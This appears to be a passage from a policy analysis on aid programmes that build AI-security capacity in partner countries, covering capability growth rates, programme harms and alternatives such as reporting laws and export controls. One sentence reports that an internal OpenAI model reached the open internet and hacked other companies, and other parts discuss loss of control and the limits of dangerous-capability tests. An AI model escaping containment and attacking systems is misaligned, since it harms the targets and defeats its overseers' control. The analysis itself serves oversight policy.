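Researchers often measure AI progress by the longest task that a system can complete about half the time, counting length as the time a skilled person would need. In 2026 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimated that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times during a 36-month programme, growing by a factor of 512. If the best systems could complete one-hour tasks when the programme began, they could complete 512-hour tasks by the end, or about three months of full-time work.

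A small change in the doubling time has a huge effect on this result. The Institute for Progress uses about seven months for software tasks, which gives a factor of about 35, and about five months for hacking skills, which gives about 147. METR's figures from January 2026 imply a doubling time of roughly seven months for the whole period since 2019 but only three months for the period since 2024, which would give a factor of 4,096.

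The trend may not last either. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress will slow or plateau by 2030, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models above the earlier trend, but the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up by August, as the Institute for Progress notes. Progress on tasks whose answers a computer can check may also fail to carry over to messier work. Even if the factor of 512 is right, a system that can complete tasks 512 times as long isn't necessarily 512 times more dangerous.

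Any of these rates would be a problem for a fixed curriculum. Officials who learned to check a chatbot's answers in the first year might by the third have to investigate an agent that had worked unsupervised for weeks. They would also have little time to prepare. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese and open models lag about eight months behind the frontier, so an ability that only a few American companies can offer when a programme starts could be available to almost anyone within the programme's first year.

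A fixed test set becomes less useful as models improve. Once every model gets nearly all the questions right, the test can't be used to distinguish a good model from a better one. A test of dangerous abilities can also give false reassurance, because it leaves out tasks that no system could do when the test was written. The unit could replace half of its questions every six months and keep the other half to compare models over time.

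The donor could keep a third of the training budget for the final year and start with skills that go out of date slowly, such as restoring backups and keeping an inventory of public systems. If it expects the worst incidents within 18 months, it should also pay an existing team in a nearby country to be on call, since the partner's new unit may not be ready.

Rapid progress also makes simple before-and-after comparisons misleading. If successful attacks on the partner's ministries rise from 10 to 20 a year while those in similar countries rise from 10 to 40, the programme has probably worked, even though attacks doubled.

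### Possible harms

The calculations so far do not subtract any harm that the measures might cause. A 5 per cent chance of contributing to a $20 million loss is an expected harm of $1 million, which would cancel most of the programme's $1.25 million benefit.

A declaration can become a substitute for action. The minister who signed it can tell parliament that the government is dealing with the matter, and officials who spend months negotiating it have less time to draft a law. An evaluator could look for governments that postponed a law or a budget and cited the declaration as a reason, though some of them would have postponed it anyway.

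Aid can also make a government depend on one supplier. The think tank CNAS (2025) noted anxiety among foreign governments about relying on American cloud providers. If all of a response team's tools ran on one American model, the team could lose them overnight under restrictions like those of June 2026. The team should run at least one drill with its main supplier's tools switched off.

Dangerous skills are harder to contain. Someone who can show that a model will help break into a hospital's computers has more or less learned how to break in, and may later work for a criminal group or a security service that spies on journalists. American law forbids aid to foreign security units when there is credible information that they have committed gross human rights violations. This vetting seems worthwhile for hacking skills, although experts complained to GAO that it creates extra work. Small units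 could also leave tests for biological weapons to institutes with secure facilities.

Some aid is unusable. State Department officials told GAO that they felt pressure to approve military aid projects quickly, which could lead to aid that the recipient can't use. An unused server can do more harm than an unused truck, because attackers may get in through it if nobody installs updates.

Finally, these measures can draw skilled people away from the countries where companies build frontier AI. A tester who spends a year in a partner country's ministry can't examine models in Washington or London during that time. State Department officials told GAO that finding enough experts to help foreign partners with cybercrime was already a challenge.

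### Other uses of the same effort

OECD and IsDB define efficiency partly by comparison with feasible alternatives, so a programme can do some good and still be the wrong choice.

A donor could instead spend the money on its own institute. For the United States, $3 million would close about 4 per cent of the gap between its testing centre's budget and the minimum that the Institute for Progress recommends. The Institute for Progress considers the centre's autonomy more important than its size. It wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official and to place staff inside AI companies. Both depend more on a White House decision than on money, so the aid budget is not the obstacle.

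Domestic law can regulate developers while they are still training models and using them internally, but partner countries can't. The Institute for Progress points out that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether they involved internal use. This requirement would probably do more to address loss of control than many foreign response teams, but an aid office can't make Congress pass the bill.

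Export controls could extend the American lead over China in AI. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing power and a lead of about eight months. Tighter controls might raise the computing advantage above a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. In the best case, the lead might exceed two years if companies also stopped Chinese developers from training models on the outputs of American models. But the institute wants to extend the American lead, and part of this estimate comes from an industry that would benefit. A longer lead reduces risk only if someone uses the extra time for safety work, and tighter controls could make China less willing to talk.

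Direct talks between the United States and China need only a few senior officials and could affect nearly all frontier developers. Even with a small chance of success, their expected value could be far higher than a single aid programme's. It is also much harder to estimate, because there is no set of past cases comparable to the 21 military projects.

These alternatives also depend on partner countries. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House says that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best current Chinese model, on advanced Nvidia chips through cloud services in Thailand. If so, American export controls work only as well as officials can monitor Thai data centres. The institute adds that American and Chinese developers both use a lot of computing power in third countries, so any US-China agreement would need inspections there too. An agenda from the Hoover Institution similarly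 combines governments' own capacity to evaluate powerful open models with three circles of international cooperation.

One measure can also multiply the benefits of another. Suppose a partner country's team can avoid a $10 million loss only if someone warns it in time, and developers report one in four serious incidents. A law that raised the reporting rate to three in four would triple the value of every team that receives the warnings.

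Offices facing budget cuts have an incentive to say that their work complements everyone else's, so this argument should be treated with some care. It doesn't justify spending equally on everything. For example, if developers report almost nothing, a reporting law should come before a second response team.

Cutting foreign aid wouldn't automatically produce a bigger domestic institute, because legislators approve the two budgets separately. The measures compete more directly for experts and senior officials' time than for money. An American president with half an hour for AI before his next meeting with Xi should spend it on the incident channel, since the aid office can design a response-team programme without him.
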